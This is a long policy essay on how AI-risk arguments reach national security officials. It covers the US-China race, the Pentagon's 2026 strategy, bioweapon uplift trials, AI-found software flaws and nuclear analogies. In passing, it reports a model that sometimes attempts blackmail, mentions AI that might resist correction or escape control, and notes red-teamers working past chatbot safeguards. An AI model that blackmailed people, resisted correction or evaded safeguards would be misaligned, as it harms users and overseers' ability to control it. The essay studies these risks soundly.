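In September 2025 Toner put the American lead at about nine months, perhaps longer. Eleven months later, China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) claimed that a gap of six to 12 months had largely closed after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in making that claim, but other evidence also shows the gap narrowing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a December 2025 Pentagon report that found it was narrowing, and a Stanford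 index that put the difference in performance at about three points, down from 17 in 2023, though index points don't convert neatly into months. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind.

If the lead is nine months, it is worth about seven and a half years of military technology by Aschenbrenner's estimate of the rate of progress, well short of the 20 to 30 years that decided the Gulf War. A six-month pause for safety would cut the lead to three months. Aschenbrenner did allow that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI began improving itself very quickly. Toner argues that a race has a finish line, and that self-improving AI would be one, but she thinks it at least as plausible that systems will simply get better and spread through the economy, with no moment at which anybody wins.

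A lead is also hard to keep. Axios, in its account of the Sullivan interview, expected each country to match the other's advances soon after they appeared, through research or spying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 alone. Mahnken said controls had worked better for nuclear weapons because the materials and know-how were well defined and few people held them. He supported chip controls but didn't think they would be enough.

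Toner said that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. This weakens the case for speed, because if China can steal a finished model, an American company that finishes sooner mainly helps China get one sooner. The third premise is therefore a reason to secure the models before trying to build them faster.

The US government hasn't acted as though it fully believes the argument. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach points out that looser export controls and commercial deals have diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Toner made a similar point about US approval of enormous data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which would be a strange choice if computing power will decide which countries dominate.

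### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, sent senior military leaders the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He told them that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. He may have meant AI systems doing what their makers intend, as critics assume, or possibly agreement among offices. Either way, he was asking them to accept problems for the sake of speed.

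The orders that followed required the department's AI office to get new models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials had to remove "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not written into law. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier's own restrictions couldn't limit military applications. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a funding review. In a speech that month, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and legally, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

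Hegseth accepted the argument almost whole, except for the part about theft. In the unclassified text he promised standards for secure data centers but asked AI companies for nothing on protecting their models from spies. (There is a classified annex, and guarding private companies isn't mainly the Pentagon's job.)

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the department now measures success by adoption rate, not reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but he did require monthly reports on deployment speed and no equivalent reports on failures.

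Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race lets AI companies and their allies replace established safety limits with looser ones. Their counterexample is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power plants to about one death per 10,000 people per year. If engineers could set such limits while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, they argue, competition with China does not justify abandoning them now. Khlaaf and Myers West add that unreliable AI in military systems gives adversaries weaknesses to exploit, so a military that rushes to adopt it could fall behind its rival.

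Starr's ceiling applied to civilian power stations, and the same arms race produced many hastily built weapons. The history shows that a country can keep safety limits during an arms race, but not that countries usually do.

It is unclear how much the race argument caused the strategy. Hegseth invoked it throughout, but an administration hostile to regulation might have issued much the same orders without it. The House and Senate armed services committees drew a different lesson. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both wrote versions of the 2026 defense bill that paired the adoption of commercial AI with governance and oversight.

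National security professionals don't seem to have settled on Hegseth's conclusion either. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54 percent of practitioners expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and slightly more of them leaned toward safety than toward speed. Fear of a war with China is a reason to want better weapons, but also a reason to finish testing them before giving them to commanders.

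### Safety as part of competing

At the June 2025 hearing, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances of winning if safety and speed conflict. Clark denied that they conflict. He said seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars, and safer AI would help American companies win customers from China. When Mahnken was asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down, he said "Absolutely". But later, when another member proposed mandatory outside checks on high-risk AI, Clark spoke of weighing safety against moving as quickly as possible, and thought it was too early to decide.

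Clark's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because buyers choose safe cars to protect themselves, while much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who never bought it. He had a better answer for Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who asked about AI that does its own research. Clark said that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor, and that a country that ignored the problem would lose the race. Beall argued that the two countries' relative speed is what counts, so the United States could take some care at home as long as it also slowed China down.

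Protecting models from theft is the easiest of these measures to defend on competitive grounds. It preserves the lead and keeps dangerous systems away from people who might remove the safeguards, so a China hawk and an AI safety researcher can support it for different reasons. Testing is harder to defend this way because it takes time, but Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner recommend it on competitive grounds in their foreword to the survey. They want AI companies to build up testing capacity, inside and outside government, instead of spending more on a capability race that everyone has already joined.

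The most developed version of this reply is Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, which the RAND Corporation published in July 2026. It builds on earlier work that divides the competition into five races: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the global market, to apply AI in the military and intelligence agencies, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson expects frequent, damaging AI accidents that fall well short of catastrophe. He therefore judges the value of getting advanced AI first by its benefits over many years, minus the losses from accidents and misuse.

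In a hypothetical example, one country adopts advanced AI immediately, gains 10 units of benefit a year and loses 4 to accidents. A rival starts two years later and gains the same 10, but manages its risks better and loses only 2. The first country nets 6 units a year and the rival nets 8, so the rival catches up eight years after the first country started, when each has a total of 48, and leads from then on.

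Jackson's case suits this audience unusually well. He describes resilience as a source of national advantage and draws on civil defense and the counterterrorism preparations that followed the September 2001 attacks. Officials can see the value of recovering quickly when an AI agent breaks something, even if they don't believe in rogue superintelligence.

But if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in superintelligence would let one power disarm another, the careful country in the example may not last the eight years, and Jackson's arithmetic is irrelevant. Jackson's argument should appeal most to officials who expect AI to be a very important technology that spreads over decades. Those who expect a single decisive breakthrough will probably want to reach it first and worry about accidents later, unless someone convinces them that the breakthrough itself could be the accident.

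## The argument from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

AI models can give scientific advice to anyone who asks, so they may enable more people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The concern is about those with far fewer resources than a major power, such as a terrorist cell, a resentful laboratory worker or a small state with a secret weapons program. Governments have long treated preventing the spread of these weapons as their responsibility, so they should make sure that someone tests powerful models for the ability to help make them and guards the models that have it.

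An official can accept this argument while believing that AI is only a tool. The premise most open to dispute is the factual claim that a model helps people make a weapon, and researchers have spent several years trying to measure whether it does.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the ability an AI system gives someone beyond what other available tools provide. A chatbot that only repeats the contents of a library book gives no uplift to someone who can borrow the book. Researchers typically measure uplift by randomly assigning volunteers to do the same task with or without a model, then comparing the results.

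Suppose 200 students attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory task, 100 with only the internet and 100 with an AI model as well. Five succeed with the internet alone and ten with the model, so the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of two. A critic could accurately report that the model doubled the success rate, and the company could accurately report that 90 percent of the students who used it failed.

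The result could also be due to chance. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about minus 2 points to plus 12, so the model may not have helped at all. If a repeat with 1,000 people in each group produced the same rates, the range would narrow to roughly 3 to 7 points. A small trial can find "no significant difference" even when there is a real one.

### From red teams to laboratory trials

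In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND Corporation study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (January 2024), teams played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and nobody tried to carry one out. The two sets of plans were statistically indistinguishable, according to the forum summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, and the experts judged none of them viable.

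The RAND researchers noticed that some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so partway through the study they added a team with long experience of language models. That team scored almost double the average of the comparable teams (Walsh, 2024). The researchers concluded that the makeup of a team mattered more than access to a model. The result might also mean that a model helps only people who know how to use it, but one team is too few to tell.

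AI companies have tightened safeguards without waiting for clear evidence of biological risk. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because its own trials had found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. That July, OpenAI made a similar decision about *ChatGPT agent*, a product that could carry out tasks on a user's computer and accounts. Its documentation says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

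*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was one of two larger trials published in February 2026. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. People with models did slightly better on most individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. The researchers' pooled estimate of the uplift was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made people less successful, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

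Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology problems and found that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the accuracy rates at about 17 percent with models and 5 percent without, so even the assisted novices were usually wrong. Models working alone often beat the novices using them. The paper also describes the Anthropic trials behind the 2025 decision and notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

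The two trials are compatible. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. An official who reads only one trial could conclude that models quadruple an amateur's abilities or that they don't help at all.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better laboratory procedures using its Claude Mythos Preview model than a control group with only the internet. Their procedures still averaged 4.3 errors that would each have ruined the work, and no participant wrote a complete one. The trial was small, with 12 people using the model and six in the control group.

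By September Anthropic judged that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside researchers assessed the public evidence for that second judgment and noted that it depends on tests that take a lot of human work. That July, OpenAI had put all three of its GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, in its high-risk category for biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

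Comparing a new model only with existing models can hide a growing danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared novices who used a new model called Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found no statistically significant difference. The report concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That doesn't follow, because the trial had no internet-only group and so couldn't measure uplift over the internet. Comparing models is still useful, since someone whom Beam refuses might turn to Kimi. But if every company measures its model only against the last one released, each could truthfully report a negligible increase while the total uplift grew.

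The safeguards also have drawbacks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Anthropic's system to switch users to a weaker model. Companies have accepted such drawbacks when they couldn't rule out a danger, so a safeguard is weak evidence that the danger is real. A busy official could easily mistake the decision to add bioweapons protections for a laboratory finding.

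### Why officials recognize the problem

Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons and limit the spread of nuclear ones, and several US departments have staff who work on enforcing those treaties. An official who hears that a chatbot might help someone make a pathogen therefore knows which offices to contact.

The scenarios are also familiar to security professionals. RAND's newsletter announcing its red-team study, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), described experts role-playing as "malicious nonstate actors". Security agencies had run exercises about terrorists with pathogens for decades, and AI changes only the attacker's source of advice.

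The argument also fits the profession's formula for risk, which combines threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists applied this formula to AI in *Converging Risks* (2026), after workshops that more than 300 people attended. AI raises the threat by increasing what hostile states and groups can do, and it may add weak points and shorten the time for a response. The federation also wrote that poor oversight of a very powerful system could make the system a threat. Officials can therefore consider loss of control using a formula they already use, but nobody seems to have measured whether people who accept the weapons argument go on to accept the argument about loss of control.

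Testing also suits the government because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. A company can't tell whether its model has correctly answered a question about nuclear warhead design unless someone with a security clearance checks the answer. The government's weapons laboratories already employ people who can do this. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (*Nature*, 2024), researchers including two from RAND urged governments to draw on decades of experience with dangerous biological research to work out what testing was needed. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, later ran a small uplift trial on its own employees with a harmless biology task.

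Nuclear weapons get less attention in this debate than biological ones, probably because advice from an AI would help less in building them. Even someone with perfect instructions would need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments have long experience guarding. A small sample of a pathogen, by contrast, could be grown into a large quantity.

### The survey's weapons specialists

The 2026 survey of national security practitioners included an optional section on chemical and biological weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that, of those who answered, 33 percent thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, 37 percent thought it would do so within two to three years, and 12 percent thought it was unlikely ever to do so.

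At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who advised on the survey, got these figures wrong. In the remarks Mauro compiled, she says 70 percent thought AI already increases the risk and 33 percent thought it would within two to three years. Those can't be separate groups, because they add up to 103 percent. One third think AI already increases the risk.

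Only 25 of the 111 respondents answered the section, most of them specialists in these weapons. The percentages fit 24 answers to this question, which would mean that eight people chose "already" and nine chose the next few years. Those roughly 17 people chose to answer the section, so their responses don't show that 70 percent of national security professionals fear AI-made bioweapons.

Other answers in the section support the same conclusion. Fifty-two percent thought AI favors attackers over defenders in biological and chemical weapons, and 12 percent thought it favors defenders. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned about AI making dual-use biology more dangerous, compared with 41 percent for chemistry. The survey's nuclear questions were about putting AI into warning and command systems, so they don't show whether officials worry that a chatbot could help someone build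 a nuclear bomb.

Hopkins said the level of agreement surprised her. She found more agreement among these respondents than in her conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Her comparison is plausible, but it is only an impression, because nobody asked a comparable group of biologists the same question.

Security specialists might agree because some have studied past weapons programs or read intelligence about groups that tried to start one, which gives them knowledge that biologists lack. A biologist who has never thought about attackers may underestimate how persistent they are. The agreement could instead come from professional habit, because people whose job is to prevent attacks learn to take a rising capability seriously before anyone uses it. They also read many of the same reports, and some may have been influenced by the safeguards that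 AI companies adopted without firm proof.

The two professions may also have read the question differently. A weapons specialist might take "meaningfully increases" the risk to mean that a capable group would save a few months, while a biologist might take it to mean that an amateur could now succeed. The written answers suggest that the specialists knew about the practical difficulties. One called designing pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but much less important than being able to grow, store and spread them.

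A forecasting exercise could help show whether security specialists agree with the argument from knowledge or from habit. Before the next laboratory trial starts, researchers could ask both professions to predict its results, including how many novices will finish with a model and how many without. If the security specialists' predictions were closer, their agreement would deserve more weight. If they consistently expected too much uplift, habit would be the better explanation.

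### Skill and materials

The main objection to the weapons argument is that information was never the hard part. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill, equipment and materials, and a chatbot provides none of them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by researchers at Los Alamos, says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence for the objection. Its participants had good equipment and models with no safety filters, but the models made no clear difference to whether they finished.

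The reply is that models can teach some of the skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Models were also more useful than experts with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed, where beginners without a teacher tend to get stuck. Hong and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. A new trial might find more uplift, but no one has tested this yet.

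How much the objection matters depends on who the attacker is. Imagine a project with three stages of planning and two of laboratory work. An amateur has an even chance at each planning stage but only a 2 percent chance at each laboratory stage, so the whole project succeeds about once in 20,000 attempts. If a model raises the odds at each planning stage to 90 percent, the figure becomes about one in 3,400. That is nearly six times better and still hopeless. A trained biologist with an even chance at each laboratory stage would go from 3 percent to 18 percent with the same help. (A real biologist would probably need less help with the planning, so the gain would be smaller.)

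The novices in most trials may therefore be the wrong people to worry about. In June 2026 Anthropic reported from its chemistry tests that its model gave more capability to users with more expertise. Officials who work on hostile states and disloyal insiders have reason to care more about that finding than about how many novices can complete laboratory tasks. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which might alarm a biosecurity official even though an AI researcher looking for uplift would treat it as the baseline.

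## The argument from cyberattack

An official who doubts that a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen has to wait for laboratory trials. Claims about software are much easier to check. If an AI company says its model found a flaw in an operating system, the company can send the details to the system's maintainers, who can test whether the flaw is real.

The argument from cyberattack usually runs like this:

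1. AI models can find flaws in software, and work out how to exploit them, faster than organizations can repair them.
2. Hostile governments and criminals will soon have such models, if they don't already.
3. The effect is already visible in software that almost everyone uses.
4. Governments should therefore help defenders get the best models first, test new models before release and speed up repairs.

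As with the weapons argument, people supply the intent and AI raises their capability.

The first premise can hold even if AI speeds up both sides. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a flaw becomes known to work out how to use it, while the software's maker needs 10 days to write a repair and customers take up to another 60 days to install it. The slowest customers are then exposed for 40 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work and the maker's work to one day each, but customers still take up to 60 days, the exposure grows to 60 days. These numbers are invented, but the National Academies gave a similar reason in 2026 for expecting AI to favor attackers at first. Attackers can compress their work into fewer steps, while much of a defender's work consists of checking alerts and coordinating people.

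The best evidence for the third premise came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and programmers had already repaired the ones described there.

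For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. After programmers repair a flaw, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had written it by April. This lets the company prove what it knew without telling attackers about unrepaired flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects secret networks, employs people who can judge such a document. Few people who warn about AI can offer their audience comparable evidence.

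Some officials might accept the demonstration and still wonder how much it matters, since known cyberattacks have rarely changed the course of a conflict. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) agrees that most have had only tactical effects, but argues that the main constraint has been a shortage of experts and that AI will ease it.

### Danzig's complaint

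Richard Danzig, President Clinton's secretary of the navy, had warned a year earlier that officials were not preparing for this. He makes the case in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), another RAND paper, and discussed it with ChinaTalk that July in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. In his view, who uses AI first matters more than whether it ultimately favors attackers or defenders. The first country to use it can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, or deter a rival by being able to threaten the rival's systems. The advantage is "significant but perishable", because others soon get similar models.

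He thought the Defense Department already knew that AI was important. "What they need to do is to get out of bed," he said. His complaint was about inaction, so more evidence that AI is powerful wouldn't address it.

Danzig attributes the delay mostly to how the military works. The Army prioritizes land warfare and the Navy prioritizes the sea, but no service does the same for cyber, so cyber does badly in budgets and promotions. Officers rotate through Cyber Command, which conducts military operations online, and then return to their main careers. A private company that fails to adapt can go out of business, but a military service has no competitor to replace it. He therefore thinks change needs determined civilian leaders working with sympathetic officers, and he thinks too few senior people understand AI in any depth.

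Officials also delay action by waiting for something better. In the 1990s, when Danzig pushed for anthrax vaccination of some troops, members of the Joint Staff wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. He suspects that talk of artificial general intelligence now serves the same purpose. He is skeptical of the concept and expects AI to improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others.

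His co-interviewer Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, had encountered a different problem. Officials told him they completely understood how important AI was, then described a process it might speed up by 30 percent over 18 months. Danzig agreed that this was part of the same failure.

Danzig also worried about how people would use these tools. If a cyberattack began after a rival had developed an offensive AI system, he asked, how would anyone know whether it was deliberate, a malfunction or something like a laboratory leak? An argument about cyberattacks can lead an official to consider AI accidents, though Danzig mostly used it to argue for moving quickly.

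### Mythos in Washington

Nine months after the interview, Anthropic gave officials something specific to respond to when it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It instead gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before other companies or governments had similar models.

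On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of some of the largest US banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. That Friday, the Bank of Canada met major Canadian lenders on the subject. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the Treasury meeting on television and spoke of "a sense of urgency".

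The administration had good reason to ignore Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and that same week an appeals court had declined, for the time being, to pause the designation. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about risk to the financial system rather than the feud. Officials don't usually call in bank chiefs to help a company they are fighting in court, so the meeting is fairly good evidence that they found the warning credible. (Many of the executives were already in town for another meeting, and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) also quotes Hassett mentioning it.) But Bessent and Powell are financial officials, so the episode is weaker evidence about generals and diplomats.

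*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports that by late April the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, did not. It also reports that 2026 was the first year Cyber Command had money set aside for AI programs, which tends to support Danzig's argument.

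President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, eight weeks after the announcement, directing agencies to design a process through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration between people worried about cyberattacks and people opposed to regulation. The president had already withdrawn one version over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, models that could find and exploit serious flaws on their own, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, prompted the order.

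The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* doesn't seem to reflect a change of mind about AI in general. Its opening section praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government moved from requests to a requirement. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department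 lifted the controls on June 30, and users got the models back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Danzig had predicted that if the government couldn't gain a say over the companies' models through collaboration, it would do so through regulation. The events of June look like a compressed version of that. But the government didn't publish the June 12 letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so it is hard to know how much fear of cyberattack motivated it. The letter applied only to foreigners, which suggests that officials were thinking more about adversaries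 getting the models than about the models being dangerous in anyone's hands.

### Access without restraint

Officials paid attention to Mythos within a day. By the summer, they had obtained access to such models for some agencies, set up a process for examining new models before release, and shown that they were willing to take a model away from foreign users.

They did not become more cautious about using AI themselves. On June 5, between the executive order and the export controls, the president signed a national security memorandum promising to give security staff the most capable models "without delay". Ondrejka (2026) welcomed this in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, in the defense publication War on the Rocks. The memorandum also directed the Pentagon to rewrite its decade-old policy on autonomy in weapons and to bring in new models faster, according to Tkeshelashvili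 and colleagues. Threat Beat, a cybersecurity publication, quotes a Nextgov report that some in the White House thought the security agencies were still adopting AI too slowly.

If the danger is that an enemy will find software flaws first, the obvious remedy is to give one's own people the same model so they can find the flaws sooner. An AI safety researcher who uses Mythos to persuade officials to slow AI development may therefore convince them to speed it up. The demonstration showed that models are powerful tools for finding flaws, but not that they are unreliable or that anyone might lose control of them, which would be reasons to hold back.

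Testing improved less than access. Respondents to the 2026 survey complained that too little was invested in evaluation and that there was no independent way to measure what the leading models can do. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes the conclusion that the government has to take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement". The survey closed about six weeks after the executive order, so its respondents couldn't have seen much of the new process at work.

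### What the cyber specialists expect

Forty-two of the 111 respondents to the 2026 survey answered its optional cybersecurity section, and most of them were specialists. They rated AI's help in finding and weaponizing software flaws as the most serious AI-related cyber risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 52 percent called it critical and 90 percent called it critical or high. AI-assisted deception of people, such as more convincing fraudulent messages, came second, with 35 percent calling it critical, while 23 percent said the same of wholly new kinds of attack.

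Seventy percent of respondents ranked attacks too fast for defenders among the top three challenges that AI would bring, and 68 percent included the lower skill that attackers would need. Ninety-two percent thought AI agents could already find flaws by themselves. The survey opened three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and nobody had asked these people the same questions in March, so it is impossible to say how many of them Mythos convinced. Cybersecurity specialists may well have held these views already.

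Eighty-one percent of respondents also thought AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list, from detecting intrusions to analyzing malicious software. Yet 57 percent expected the balance to tilt toward attackers in the near term. Both could be right if defenders' tools improve but their organizations take years to use them. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and Cyber Command, told Axios that defenders need to improve their code continually, not in response to one episode at a time.

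### Better tools and old flaws

Some people think the alarm is misplaced because defenders can use the same models as attackers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that neither side is certain to gain the advantage and that governments can influence the outcome through the research they fund (CNAS 2025). Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers some evidence that the models help defenders. By June its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

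Finding a flaw doesn't repair it, however. In the earlier example, the exposure comes entirely from customers' delay in installing repairs, which a better tool for finding flaws would not shorten. If customers installed the repair in 10 days instead of 60, their exposure would fall to 10 days even though attackers had AI. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that every business that uses software strengthen its defenses within months, and that the government help decide which repairs come first. Defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but they would have to do a great deal of dull work quickly.

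Several survey respondents raised a stronger objection, that AI is mostly revealing how bad security already was. One wrote, "I don't think AI systems will break security," and expected them instead to be very efficient at exploiting gaps that most organizations already have. Another thought the most likely victims were water systems, rural power companies and town governments, which have little money for security. If they are right, a government that spent its effort on restricting models would be neglecting the cheaper remedy of fixing existing gaps.

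The objection changes what an official should do next, but it doesn't refute the first premise, since a neglected flaw becomes more dangerous when more people can find it. It also makes the argument less useful to anyone who hopes it will lead officials on to other AI risks, because someone who concludes that small water companies need better IT staff can work on that without thinking about AI again. Some respondents, however, thought basic security failures were the most likely cause of many other problems, including the theft of models and AI systems escaping control.

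### A warning from the seller

Anthropic was selling a remedy for the danger it announced, and a warning to officials that a product is too dangerous to release also advertises the product's abilities. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos to its partners and other participants, and set a price for use after that. It wrote in the same announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy that would benefit an American AI company. Axios reported that OpenAI was meanwhile quickly approaching federal, state and foreign governments with a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

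According to Cybersecurity Dive, survey respondents feared more generally that the government's dependence on the industry's expertise would let companies shape their own regulation.

There are reasons to think the warning was more than advertising. Programmers repaired real flaws. On the day of the limited release, the independent developer Simon Willison judged it necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), although he presumably had to rely on what the company had published. Taking security warnings seriously also hurt the company two months later, when the government blocked foreigners from its best models and it had to withdraw them for 19 days. Anthropic can't have planned that, so it doesn't prove the company was sincere, but other companies may have noticed what can happen when officials believe a model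 is dangerous.

Officials don't need to know the company's motives if they can test its claims. The June order gives them up to 30 days to examine a model themselves, if its developer volunteers it and the government has enough skilled people to do the work.

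## Comparisons with nuclear weapons

Officials who can't test a claim about AI may ask what AI resembles, and a common answer is nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were a new technology that could kill millions, governments raced to build them, and national security professionals have studied the results for eighty years. Those professionals will all recognize the comparison, but they may each take it to mean something different.

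Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The lessons in them, and in the policy debate around them, come down to about five comparisons, and a listener has to accept something different for each:

- Manhattan Project: one country can build a decisive AI before anyone else, and ought to.
- Deterrence: rivals can restrain each other with threats, without trusting each other.
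- Arms control: rivals would prefer a shared limit to a race, and can check that the other side is keeping to it.
- Accidents: a powerful system can hurt its owner when no enemy has touched it.
- Compton's estimate: somebody should decide how large a chance of disaster is acceptable before taking the step that risks it.

An official can accept one of these comparisons and reject the rest, and some of them conflict. For example, people usually cite the Manhattan Project as a reason to hurry, but Compton's estimate, from the same project, is a reason to stop and calculate the risk first.

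The differences between AI and nuclear weapons damage some of the comparisons more than others.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible ingredients | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and detect | Chips and data centers are visible; better algorithms are not | Weakens arms control and deterrence |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Weakens the Manhattan Project |
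| Civilian use | Power stations, largely separate from weapons | The same model can write a school essay or attack a network | Weakens arms control, and makes sabotage costlier |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a finished model can copy the file | Weakens all attempts to keep a lead or a limit |
| Harm without an enemy | Accidents and false alarms | Accidents, and perhaps a system that resists correction | Strengthens accidents and Compton's estimate |

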